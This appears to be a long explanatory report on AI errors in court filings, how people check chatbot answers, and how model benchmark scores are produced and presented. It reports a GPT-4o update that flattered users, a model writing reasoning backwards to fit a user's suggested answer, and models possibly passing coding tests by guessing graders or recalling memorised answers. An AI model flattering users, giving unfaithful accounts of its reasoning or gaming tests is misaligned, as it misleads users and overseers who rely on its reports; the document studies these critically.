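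In October 2025 Wingate told a senator that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. According to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*, he called the order's publication "a lapse in human oversight". By then he had issued a longer-lasting injunction that incorporated the corrected order by reference, which made it part of the injunction without repeating its text. In Latour's terms, the corrected order became a settled premise of the injunction.

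The corrected order still cited a case that doesn't exist. According to an extract from the appeal court's opinion in Hot Air's commentary *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), this came out at the oral argument, which the court had scheduled for 31 August 2026. The nonexistent case was attributed to the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and was apparently the one that Mississippi Today had pointed out 13 months earlier. Nothing in the order or the injunction led readers to that report.

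On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the Fifth Circuit cancelled the injunction and sent the case to a different judge. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) recounts that the district court had called the errors in its order "clerical" and maintained that they did not affect its reasoning. The appeal judges were not persuaded. National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) quotes them noting that the district judge, Wingate, had cut the invented facts without explaining why the order should stand without them.

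Besides the problem with the chatbot, the Fifth Circuit found that Wingate had misread the law and accepted the plaintiffs' claims while barely considering the state's arguments. An order with the same reasoning might have failed on appeal even if it had been carefully checked.

According to the law firm Dechert, an Oklahoma judge drafted an order that cited two cases that do not exist. He told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research.

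Reports that governments buy can have the same problem. In 2025 the Australian government published a review that it had bought from Deloitte, a consultancy, for about A$440,000. The review examined the software that penalises unemployed people who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited publications that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from the judgment in Amato, the case in which the government had given up its defence of Robodebt. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model for part of the work, and agreed to repay part of the fee. The department said that the recommendations had not changed. Rudge noticed that the corrected version sometimes replaced a single false reference with several new ones. He wondered whether the original claims had rested on any source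 at all, a question that Wingate's corrected order also raises.

### What the case counts can show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, the best-known list of court cases involving hallucinated AI output. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few judicial decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The software vendor Vaquill (2026) found 2,184 cases in the version updated on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American.

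Charlotin's list has grown quickly, from 1,352 cases on 25 April 2026 to 1,398 on 8 May, or about 3.5 a day over that short period. From then until 10 October it grew by an average of about 5 a day. Charlotin reportedly said in September that growth had levelled off, but the total can still rise when that happens. A steady five new cases a day would add about 150 a month to the list without the problem, measured by new cases, getting worse.

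The running totals don't show whether he is right, because they count cases by the date he added them, not the date the court decided them. Adding a batch of old cases could inflate one month's count. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026), which covered incidents up to mid-December 2025, described that year as an "explosion", so any levelling off would have been at a high level.

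The list also cannot show how common fake citations are. That would require knowing how many documents were filed in court and how many contained fakes that nobody caught or that no judge wrote about. Suppose lawyers and litigants file 1,000 documents with fake citations in one month and courts write about 10% of them, adding 100 cases to the list. A year later, they file 500 in a month, but courts are more alert and write about 30%, adding 150 cases, so the list grows faster even though the number of documents with fake citations has halved.

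Comparisons between tools and countries have the same problem. ChatGPT appears often among the incidents where the tool is known, but a chatbot that popular would be expected to, even if it were no worse than its rivals. The Straits Times reports that Charlotin's data suggest specialised legal tools are more reliable, but fewer people use them. Researchers have also tested those tools directly by asking them questions and counting the bad answers, which is a better measure. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found rates of 17% to 33%. These are rates per question, and a lawyer who reads the cases before citing them will catch many of the errors.

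Totals also vary with the counting rules. In June 2026 Charlotin had counted 59 cases from Britain. By late October, Matthew Lee, a London barrister, had listed 100 in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), but he includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. When his list stood at 38, people representing themselves accounted for 21 cases and lawyers for 10.

### Who has to check

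Lee writes in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* that the basic discipline after *Ayinde* is that an authority must exist and "must say what you claim it says". A lawyer can confirm that a case exists by looking it up, but has to read it to confirm what it says. UNC Law Library reports that one American state has amended its court rules to require verification of both in filings. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), papers for a federal rules committee meeting in October 2026 advised against adding a special certification for AI, on the grounds that judges already have the powers they need.

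A duty to verify suits legal citations because they are easy to check without the other side's cooperation. Anyone with access to a law library can look for a case, usually within minutes, and the lawyer who wants to rely on it is the obvious person to do so. The subpostmasters in the Horizon cases had no comparable way to check the system's output. When the party offering computer output also holds the records that could expose a mistake, it makes more sense to require that party to show that the output is reliable.

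American judges have been considering a rule on computer output in federal trials, proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Existing Rule 702 requires an expert's testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, properly applied. A party might avoid these requirements by submitting a program's conclusion without an expert, or through a witness who only ran the program. The version of Rule 707 published for comment in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered in this way. It exempted the output of simple scientific instruments, and the accompanying note gave a mercury thermometer as an example.

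The exemption for simple instruments makes sense for a thermometer, which a court shouldn't need an expert to read. It is harder to apply to a pulse oximeter, which a judge might well call simple even though it makes errors on darker skin. It matters more that someone has tested the instrument on people like the one in the case than that it looks simple.

In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) set out a redraft that covers only artificial intelligence. The party offering AI output must show that it will help the judge or jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, and that a reliable method produced it and was reliably applied to the case. This "ordinarily" requires an expert, but a court may accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The other side must get reasonable notice. The redraft drops the exception for simple instruments, leaving only the one for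 facts that a court may accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them.

The committee moved away from "machine-generated" because most commenters found the term too broad. The redraft defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A mercury thermometer no longer needs an exemption, since it isn't AI, but the narrower wording may also exclude some software. A program that only adds up a branch's accounts, as Horizon did, would probably fall outside the definition. In October, experts who addressed the committee struggled to separate AI output from "ordinary uses of software", Baker Botts reports.

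Under the draft note that accompanies the rule, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that its method has not been shown to be reliable. The party offering the result can overcome this by having an expert explain how the system was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. This is the reasoning behind calibration, and it has the same weakness. An error rate of one in 10,000 would have sounded excellent for Horizon, even if half the shortfalls that led to prosecutions were false. The note partly addresses this by having courts consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case at hand. Courts should also consider whether independent evaluators had access to the system and whether the other side has been told enough about how it works.

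The committee also worried that once a court admits the output, lawyers can't cross-examine a program in front of the jury as they could an expert. The note suggests that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

Even if the rule took effect, it would not cover most of the cases above. It would not apply to state courts or to letters from a benefits agency. The federal rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing, so the rule would not cover a score like Loomis's even in a federal court. Nor would it cover fake citations, because they are legal argument and not evidence.

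Commentators also disagree about whether the rule is needed now. Some told the committee that there was no problem yet to solve. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2025 the committee voted 8 to 1 to publish the first version, with the Justice Department against, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A year later it chose not to send the redraft out for comment until it had heard from technical experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. On 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

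## How people use and check chatbot answers, 2022 to 2026

Most people who ask a chatbot a question check the answer only if they think it is worth the trouble. Unlike a lawyer who cites a case, they have no duty to check it and no opponent who may check it too.

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka wrote about automation bias in 1996, well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. It can lead a pilot to make an error of omission, such as overlooking a fire because no alarm sounded, or an error of commission, such as shutting down an engine after a false alarm even though her other instruments show that it is running normally. Someone who copies a chatbot's wrong answer into a report also makes an error of commission.

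### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how often people make such errors with a chatbot. They gave 359 people at a university laboratory seven puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

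The researchers randomly assigned 121 people to work alone. The other 238 could consult ChatGPT in the same window as often as they liked, or not at all. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time.

People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it gave correct answers and 31.5% when it gave wrong ones. They opened it for slightly more than half the puzzles. When they opened it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 on average, against 65 for people who worked alone.

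Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI answer without evaluating it critically. The 79.8% is weak evidence for that, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents and opened the chatbot to confirm it would count as having surrendered. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, since it compares randomly assigned groups. The drop is 14.3 points across all the puzzles, or about 27 points across the puzzles for which people opened the chatbot, assuming its presence made no difference to the rest.

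The participants also had some reason to trust the chatbot. Nobody had told them that it would be wrong about half the time, and ChatGPT does much better than that on many everyday questions. Even this sabotaged version helped them overall. If it was right on exactly half the puzzles, people with access to it got about 51% right on average, compared with 45.8% for those without. If its right answers had still helped and its wrong answers had still hurt by the same amounts, access would have raised the average score as long as the chatbot was wrong on fewer than about 64% of the puzzles.

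In a later experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some of them 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, against 20.0% for people who had neither payment nor feedback. They also accepted more of its right answers, 92.2% against 87.6%. So people can learn when to rely on a chatbot, at least if they are told within seconds whether their answers are right. The experiment can't separate the effects of payment and feedback, since the same people received both. Even with both, they got only 45.5% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had to work without it.

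People also turn down good advice. In an experiment on time pressure, participants with 30 seconds per puzzle followed the chatbot's right answers 67.4% of the time and its wrong answers 72.3% of the time, though some may have run out of time. About a third of all participants, 170 of 485, used the chatbot once or never. Shaw and Nave also cite earlier research in which people used an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake (known as algorithm aversion), and other research in which people often preferred an algorithm's judgment to a person's on structured tasks. A general warning that people trust machines too much would therefore be bad advice for some people.

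### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Chatbots would be easier to rely on sensibly if their wrong answers looked different from their right ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States answers from three models, the newest a version of GPT-4o. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

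The researchers compared these estimates with what they call the model's confidence, a probability that users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true".

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the participants' estimates did. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' probability was higher for the right one about 75% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 78% on trivia. The participants' estimates were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the useful information in the models' probabilities about which answers to doubt did not reach the participants.

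Participants also generally overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately picked many questions on which the models were unsure. Two of the models got only 50% and 55% right. Participants who expected better might have been correct about the questions people ordinarily ask. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants had so much trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, but their lack of specialist knowledge probably does. They were also judging trivia answers and had been told not to look anything up.

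In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure", so they understood the wording. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In the same comparison of one right and one wrong answer as before, people who read long explanations gave the right one the higher confidence number 54% of the time. People who saw only the answer and the model's stated confidence did so 57% of the time, a difference too small to count as evidence that length mattered.

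The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's own probability, with "I am not sure" attached to its less probable answers. People judged these answers more accurately. But they still did no better than before when they had to choose an answer themselves, because knowing that option C is doubtful doesn't tell anyone whether to pick A, B or D.

People who overrule a model without knowing the subject can make their answers less accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. These models are now old, and newer ones may express doubt differently, but a reader who can't judge the subject would face the same difficulty with any model.

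### Citations as a signal of trust

A link or numbered citation should help readers, since they can check the source instead of judging the answer by its tone. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether citations also make people trust an answer before they check the source, in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. In March 2024 they had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, some saw one per answer, and some saw five. About half of those who saw citations got random links taken from other participants' questions.

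Answers without citations got an average rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for answers with five. A single citation therefore seems to have raised ratings almost as much as five did. Each citation was a number in brackets, and people had to hover over it to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about one in ten.

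Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but their figures support this less well than they support the general effect of citations. In their analysis, having any citation raised trust ratings by 0.39 points, and the citation being random lowered them by 0.27, for a net gain of about 0.13. Chance alone could easily produce a gain that small, since it is only slightly more than one standard error, even if all ten ratings from each person are counted as independent.

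The loss of 0.27 points for random citations is also odd. Participants who didn't hover over the citation number couldn't know that the link was irrelevant. If people discovered the bad links in only one answer in ten, they would have had to rate those answers nearly three points lower to move the average by 0.27. But they gave an average of 7.55 to answers whose random citations they had checked, about the same as answers with no citations. Their ratings also didn't fall significantly on the questions that followed. Part of the gap may therefore reflect which people happened to be in each group.

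People who checked citations gave lower ratings, but this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust. They may have checked because they already had doubts. Hovering over a citation reveals only an address, which doesn't show whether the page supports the answer, even if the website is respectable.

In this experiment, ChatGPT wrote each answer first, and other software then searched Google for pages that resembled it. Even the relevant citations were therefore not the sources of the answers, though a reader might reasonably take a bracketed number to mean that the chatbot had consulted the page. A cited page could still be good evidence if it confirmed the answer, but she would have to read it to find out.

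### Records from outside the laboratory

Few people seem to open the sources cited in AI summaries when they search the web. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzes the browsing records of 900 American adults who agreed to be tracked. In March 2025, about 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, and 88% of those summaries cited at least three sources. People clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

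They also clicked on an ordinary search result in only 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with a summary and 16% of visits without. These comparisons don't show how summaries affect behaviour, because some kinds of search were more likely to produce a summary. Only 8% of searches of one or two words produced one, compared with 53% of searches of ten words or more. Someone who types the name of her bank wants to visit its website, while someone who asks how many feet are in a mile may need only the answer.

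The 1% figure doesn't depend on that comparison, but it covers only one way of checking. A user might scroll past the summary, already know the answer, or compare the summary with another site she reads later. The researchers also had to repeat each search in April to see whether it produced a summary, so in some cases they may have counted one that the user never saw.

People's stated views of AI summaries are quite different from their behavior. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports on an August 2025 survey of 5,153 American adults. Among those who had come across AI summaries, 53% had at least some trust in the information, including only 6% who trusted it a lot, and 46% had little or no trust in it. Even if only distrusting users ever clicked on a source, they would have done so in only about one visit in 46, assuming that people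 in the browsing study held similar views and that trusting and distrusting users saw summaries equally often.

The low rate of clicking means that survey answers about trust are a poor guide to how often people look at the evidence. It doesn't mean that the distrusting users believed the summaries, since they may have ignored them altogether. By February 2026, 60% of American adults said they read AI summaries, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that more Americans are using chatbots while opinions of AI lean negative, even among younger adults.

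Stated trust can still be some guide to behaviour. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants who said they trusted AI more also followed more of the chatbot's wrong answers. But they answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have affected how much trust they reported.

Users sometimes express doubts about a chatbot's answers in the conversation itself. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations, each with several exchanges, between users and the company's chatbot, Claude, during one week in January 2026. Users checked a fact in 8.7% of the conversations and questioned the reasoning in 15.8%. When Claude produced something like a document, a program or an interactive tool, users gave more detailed instructions at the start but checked facts less often, in 5.5% of conversations compared with 9.2% of the rest.

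A document that looks finished may discourage questions. But users may also have run the program or shown the document to a colleague, which Anthropic couldn't see. Some work, such as choosing a screen layout, may have contained few facts to check.

Anthropic's numbers also come from an AI model. Claude Sonnet 4 read the conversations and decided whether each behaviour was present, and Anthropic gives no error rate for those decisions. Because fact-checking is rare, even a low error rate can change the figure substantially. If users actually checked facts in 5% of conversations, and the model caught all of these but wrongly flagged 4% of the others, the published figure would be about 8.8%.

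In September 2026 Anthropic published *How people check Claude's work*, based on interviews with 129 people who had signed up for its courses. Of these, 51% described checking Claude's output against something outside the conversation, such as documents, tests, their own data or another person. This is compatible with the earlier figure of 8.7%, which is a share of conversations, because the 51% counts people who could describe at least one occasion when they had checked. The interviewees were mostly experienced users who had volunteered to talk about their habits, so they probably check more than most users do.

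Sixty-two of them named something that made checking difficult. The main complaint was lack of expertise, though Anthropic had expected it to be lack of time. Some people without technical training had followed Claude's guidance on software projects even though they couldn't tell good code from bad. One person watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's advice about plants. Of the 18 who gave a substantial account of an error they had missed, half said the error had changed how they worked.

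### Asking the model to explain itself

A user who lacks expertise may ask the chatbot how it reached its answer. The model generates the explanation the same way it generated the answer, and its training included many explanations written by people. The explanation is therefore not guaranteed to match the computation that produced the answer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's computation with the model's own description of it. The researchers traced which internal parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, influenced one another as it answered. To add 36 and 59, the model followed two paths at once. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out the last digit, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Combining the two results gave 95. When the researchers asked how it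 had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, write down 5 and carry the 1.

The school method is correct, and anyone who follows it will also get 95. The explanation is therefore good evidence that the answer is right, but it misdescribes how the model found it. A wrong answer could come with an equally confident explanation. Other models may add in ways even less like the school method. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers in the shape of a helix. They propose that the models add two numbers by manipulating this helix.

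Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model uses that text when it writes the rest, so the text can affect the answer, but it may still leave out something important. In one case that Lindsey and colleagues traced, a user suggested an answer to a hard calculation, and the model worked backwards to write steps that made the suggestion look like the result. In an easier case, the written steps matched what the researchers found inside the model.

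A reader who saw only the text couldn't have told which case it was. These examples show that a plausible account of the steps doesn't prove that the model took them. But they are individual examples from one model that is now old, so they can't show how often written reasoning is misleading.

Written reasoning is still useful if readers can check it. They can redo a sum or test whether a conclusion follows from its premises, regardless of where the steps came from. To check facts, they need a source outside the conversation. After missing errors, some of the people Anthropic interviewed began requiring Claude to quote its source text before giving a recommendation. This is more useful than asking Claude whether it is sure, provided someone finds the passage in the original document. In ten interviews, people described using a second AI to check the first. That can catch mistakes, but two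 models trained on similar text may make the same error.

### What a check is worth

Looking things up takes time, and for many answers it isn't worth it. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, L the cost of acting on a wrong answer, d the chance that a check reveals the mistake, and c the cost of the check. If a check never leads anyone to reject a right answer, it is worthwhile on average when

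p × d × L > c

The figures in these examples are invented. Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot whether a museum is open on Monday, and 5% of its answers to such questions are wrong. If she is about to book a £400 coach that she can't cancel, her expected loss from trusting the answer is 0.05 × £400 = £20. Checking the museum's website would take about £1 worth of her time and almost certainly reveal any mistake, so she should check. If she lives across the road and a wasted trip would cost her £2, her expected loss is only 10p, so she can reasonably walk over without checking.

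Now suppose the owner of a small business asks whether he must pay tax on a grant. The chance of a wrong answer is 10%, and a mistake would cost him £1,000. An accountant would charge £150 and catch nine mistakes in ten. Paying her would save an average of 0.10 × 0.9 × £1,000 = £90, which is less than her fee. He should hire her only if the chance of error is above

p = c / (d × L) = 150 / (0.9 × 1,000) ≈ 17%

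He could instead reread the answer himself, at a cost of £5 in time. If he knows nothing about tax and would notice only one mistake in 20, rereading saves him an average of £5, which only covers the cost of his time. This fits the complaint about expertise in Anthropic's interviews, since people often have time to reread an answer but are unlikely to find the error if they don't know the subject. If the owner might also replace a right answer with a wrong one, as Steyvers and colleagues' participants sometimes did, rereading could leave him worse off.

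A good warning from the chatbot would help him more. If an adviser has 100 such answers for different clients and 10 are wrong, sending all 100 to the accountant would cost £15,000 and save £9,000. But if the chatbot marks 25 answers as doubtful, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones, sending only those 25 would cost £3,750 and save £7,200. The other 75 contain two wrong answers, an error rate of less than 3%, so it makes sense to leave them unchecked. It therefore matters that Steyvers and colleagues' participants received so little of the information available from the models' probabilities.

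The formula's result also depends on whose losses L includes. An officer who saves five minutes by not looking up a football match may lose nothing if the match turns out to be invented, while other people have to make a decision based on a false report. The check looks like a waste of time to him, even though it would be worthwhile once everyone's losses are counted. Shaw and Nave's payment of 20 cents per answer made accuracy matter more to the person answering, and an organisation can do something similar by making the person who submits a report responsible for checking it.

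Users seldom know how often a chatbot is wrong, and the rate can change when a company updates its model. Users can end up acting on more wrong answers after a chatbot improves if they check it less. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, and its users check every answer and catch nine mistakes in ten. They act on wrong answers 1% of the time. If a new version is wrong only 2% of the time and they stop checking, they will act on wrong answers twice as often as before. Stopping can still be the right choice if mistakes do little harm and checking took a lot of work, but an office that did this with its safety reports would make them less reliable.

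## The choices behind deployed models and their evaluation scores, 2025 and 2026

A company can change a chatbot without telling its users what it changed or why. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and people soon noticed that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Someone who asked about the same business plan before and after the update might have got a much more enthusiastic assessment the second time.

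GPT-4o's users learned that their ratings had begun to count for more in training only because the company explained it after a public embarrassment. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure in advance. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform businesses that build on the models, and publish a summary of the training content. The public gets only the summary, which would not have revealed the change in how GPT-4o's ratings were used.

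Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that, under the Act, benchmarks will also help to show whether high-risk systems are accurate enough and to decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. They work for the European Commission but wrote in their own names. They reviewed about 100 critiques of benchmarks and concluded that benchmarks should meet the same transparency demands as the models.

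Many customers know a model mainly from its launch announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the company's flagship model on 3 September 2026, contains dozens of scores. According to a note under the tables, OpenAI ran its own models in a research environment or through its programming interface, so ChatGPT's output may differ slightly. The difference is larger for the cybersecurity results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. The version that went on sale refuses to write such attacks. The score is therefore nearly useless to a customer who wants to know what she is buying, though it helps in judging what could happen if the safeguards failed.

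### The ability and the tasks

Test designers choose what to measure and which tasks will represent it. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple puzzle games with no instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. The foundation uses it to study how well an AI explores, forms a picture of an unfamiliar environment, and plans. GPT-6 Astra almost reached the maximum score on one version of the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls this a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life.

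The scale can also be misread. People can solve all the games, but an ordinary person would not necessarily score 100%, because the score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it leaves out anyone who gave up. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

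SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a report of a problem and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. Companies have used the results to measure how well models do software engineering, but the tasks leave out much of a software engineer's job, such as finding out what customers need or deciding that a feature isn't worth building.

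### The answer key

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that can take an expert hours or days. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and software marks the answer right or wrong. People had to write the stored answers, so the scores still depend partly on human judgment. In May 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

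The final count was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the revision of 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 147 of the original 350, or 42%. In Tier 4, the hardest part, 12 of the 50 problems were corrected and seven were removed. If all 19 had wrong stored answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the old Tier 4. Some may have had other faults, such as unclear wording, so the highest achievable score was probably above 62%. Part of any rise from an old score to a new one could therefore come from the corrections.

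The new Tier 4 has 43 problems. Two are public and Epoch normally scores models on the other 41, so each problem is worth about 2.4 percentage points. Astra's published score of 97.6% corresponds to solving 40 of the 41.

On such a small test, a difference of a few problems can look like a large change in score. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch announcement. She found that the figure for Fable 5.1, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had gone from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83% in little more than a day. Those percentages correspond to 36, 32 and 34 problems. The announcement has since gone back to 87.8%.

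OpenAI also paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Fortune (2025) reported that this did not become public until OpenAI unveiled its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on the test, where earlier models had scored below 2%. Anyone who thought that no AI company had seen the problems lacked a fact they needed to judge o3's score, although the funding doesn't show that the score was wrong.

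### Memory and the harness

A language model needs other software, called a harness, to play a game. The harness shows the model the screen, passes on its moves and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts.

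| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two figures most people quoted, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. The gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points when both use "max" effort and 45.1 when both use "high". Effort hardly matters with the adapter but matters a great deal with the Standard harness, although Astra did worse there with a little reasoning than with none.

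OpenAI had argued for changing the harness before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8%. Its engineers found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest part of the record instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

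ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, already used both settings, so the adapter score is more relevant to a firm that plans to use Astra in Codex. Someone comparing models from different companies under the same conditions needs the Standard score. Both scores measure the model together with a harness, because a model cannot be scored without one.

### Attempts and settings

The number of attempts matters too, and its effect is hard to predict. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol solved 55.9% in one. If all the tasks were equally hard and Sol's attempts were independent, four attempts should have brought it to

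1 − (1 − 0.559)^4 ≈ 96%

It reached 68.7%, because another attempt rarely helps with a task the model can't do. This formula can recover a one-attempt score from a four-attempt score only if its assumptions hold, so developers need to publish both, as OpenAI did here. Some testers allow only one attempt. Epoch AI does this in its test on unsolved mathematics problems, where each model has a budget of $300 and 72 hours per problem.

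OpenAI's launch announcement reports the highest score at any effort level. A draft the company sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, the score ARC Prize's table lists for "max" effort. The published version gave 99.9%, the score listed for "high". The difference is small here, but where effort affects scores more, the best results on different tests may come from different settings, and a customer who picks one setting may not get all of them.

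Other figures changed after publication. Forlini found that Astra's published rate on an internal hallucination test, which counts misleading claims, changed from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. It said the edits were meant to give the best estimate of how the available model performs. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that Astra's technical report didn't even give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

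The number of questions on the test would help readers interpret the difference between 4.2% and 2%. With 240 questions, those rates would mean about ten bad answers and about five, and two runs of the same model could easily differ by that much. With 5,000 questions, they would mean 210 and 100. Chance could hardly explain that gap, so somebody must have changed the model, the settings or the marking.

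### Graders that are too strict and too lenient

SWE-bench Verified grades a model's work with tests that programmers wrote for their own solution to the problem, so a correct solution can fail if it differs from theirs. In one task, the tests require a function named `get_annotation`, but the description given to the model never mentions that name. A model that fixes the problem but names its function something else gets no credit.

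OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

This doesn't mean that 59.4% of the benchmark is faulty, because OpenAI deliberately looked where a strong model had trouble. The share of all 500 tasks is

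0.594 × 138 ≈ 82

82 / 500 = 16.4%

That is a minimum, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. A model that solved every task except the faulty ones would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room for honest improvement. Any model that scored 90% would have had to pass at least 32 of the tasks that the engineers judged extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written, perhaps by guessing what the tests checked for or by reproducing memorized answers.

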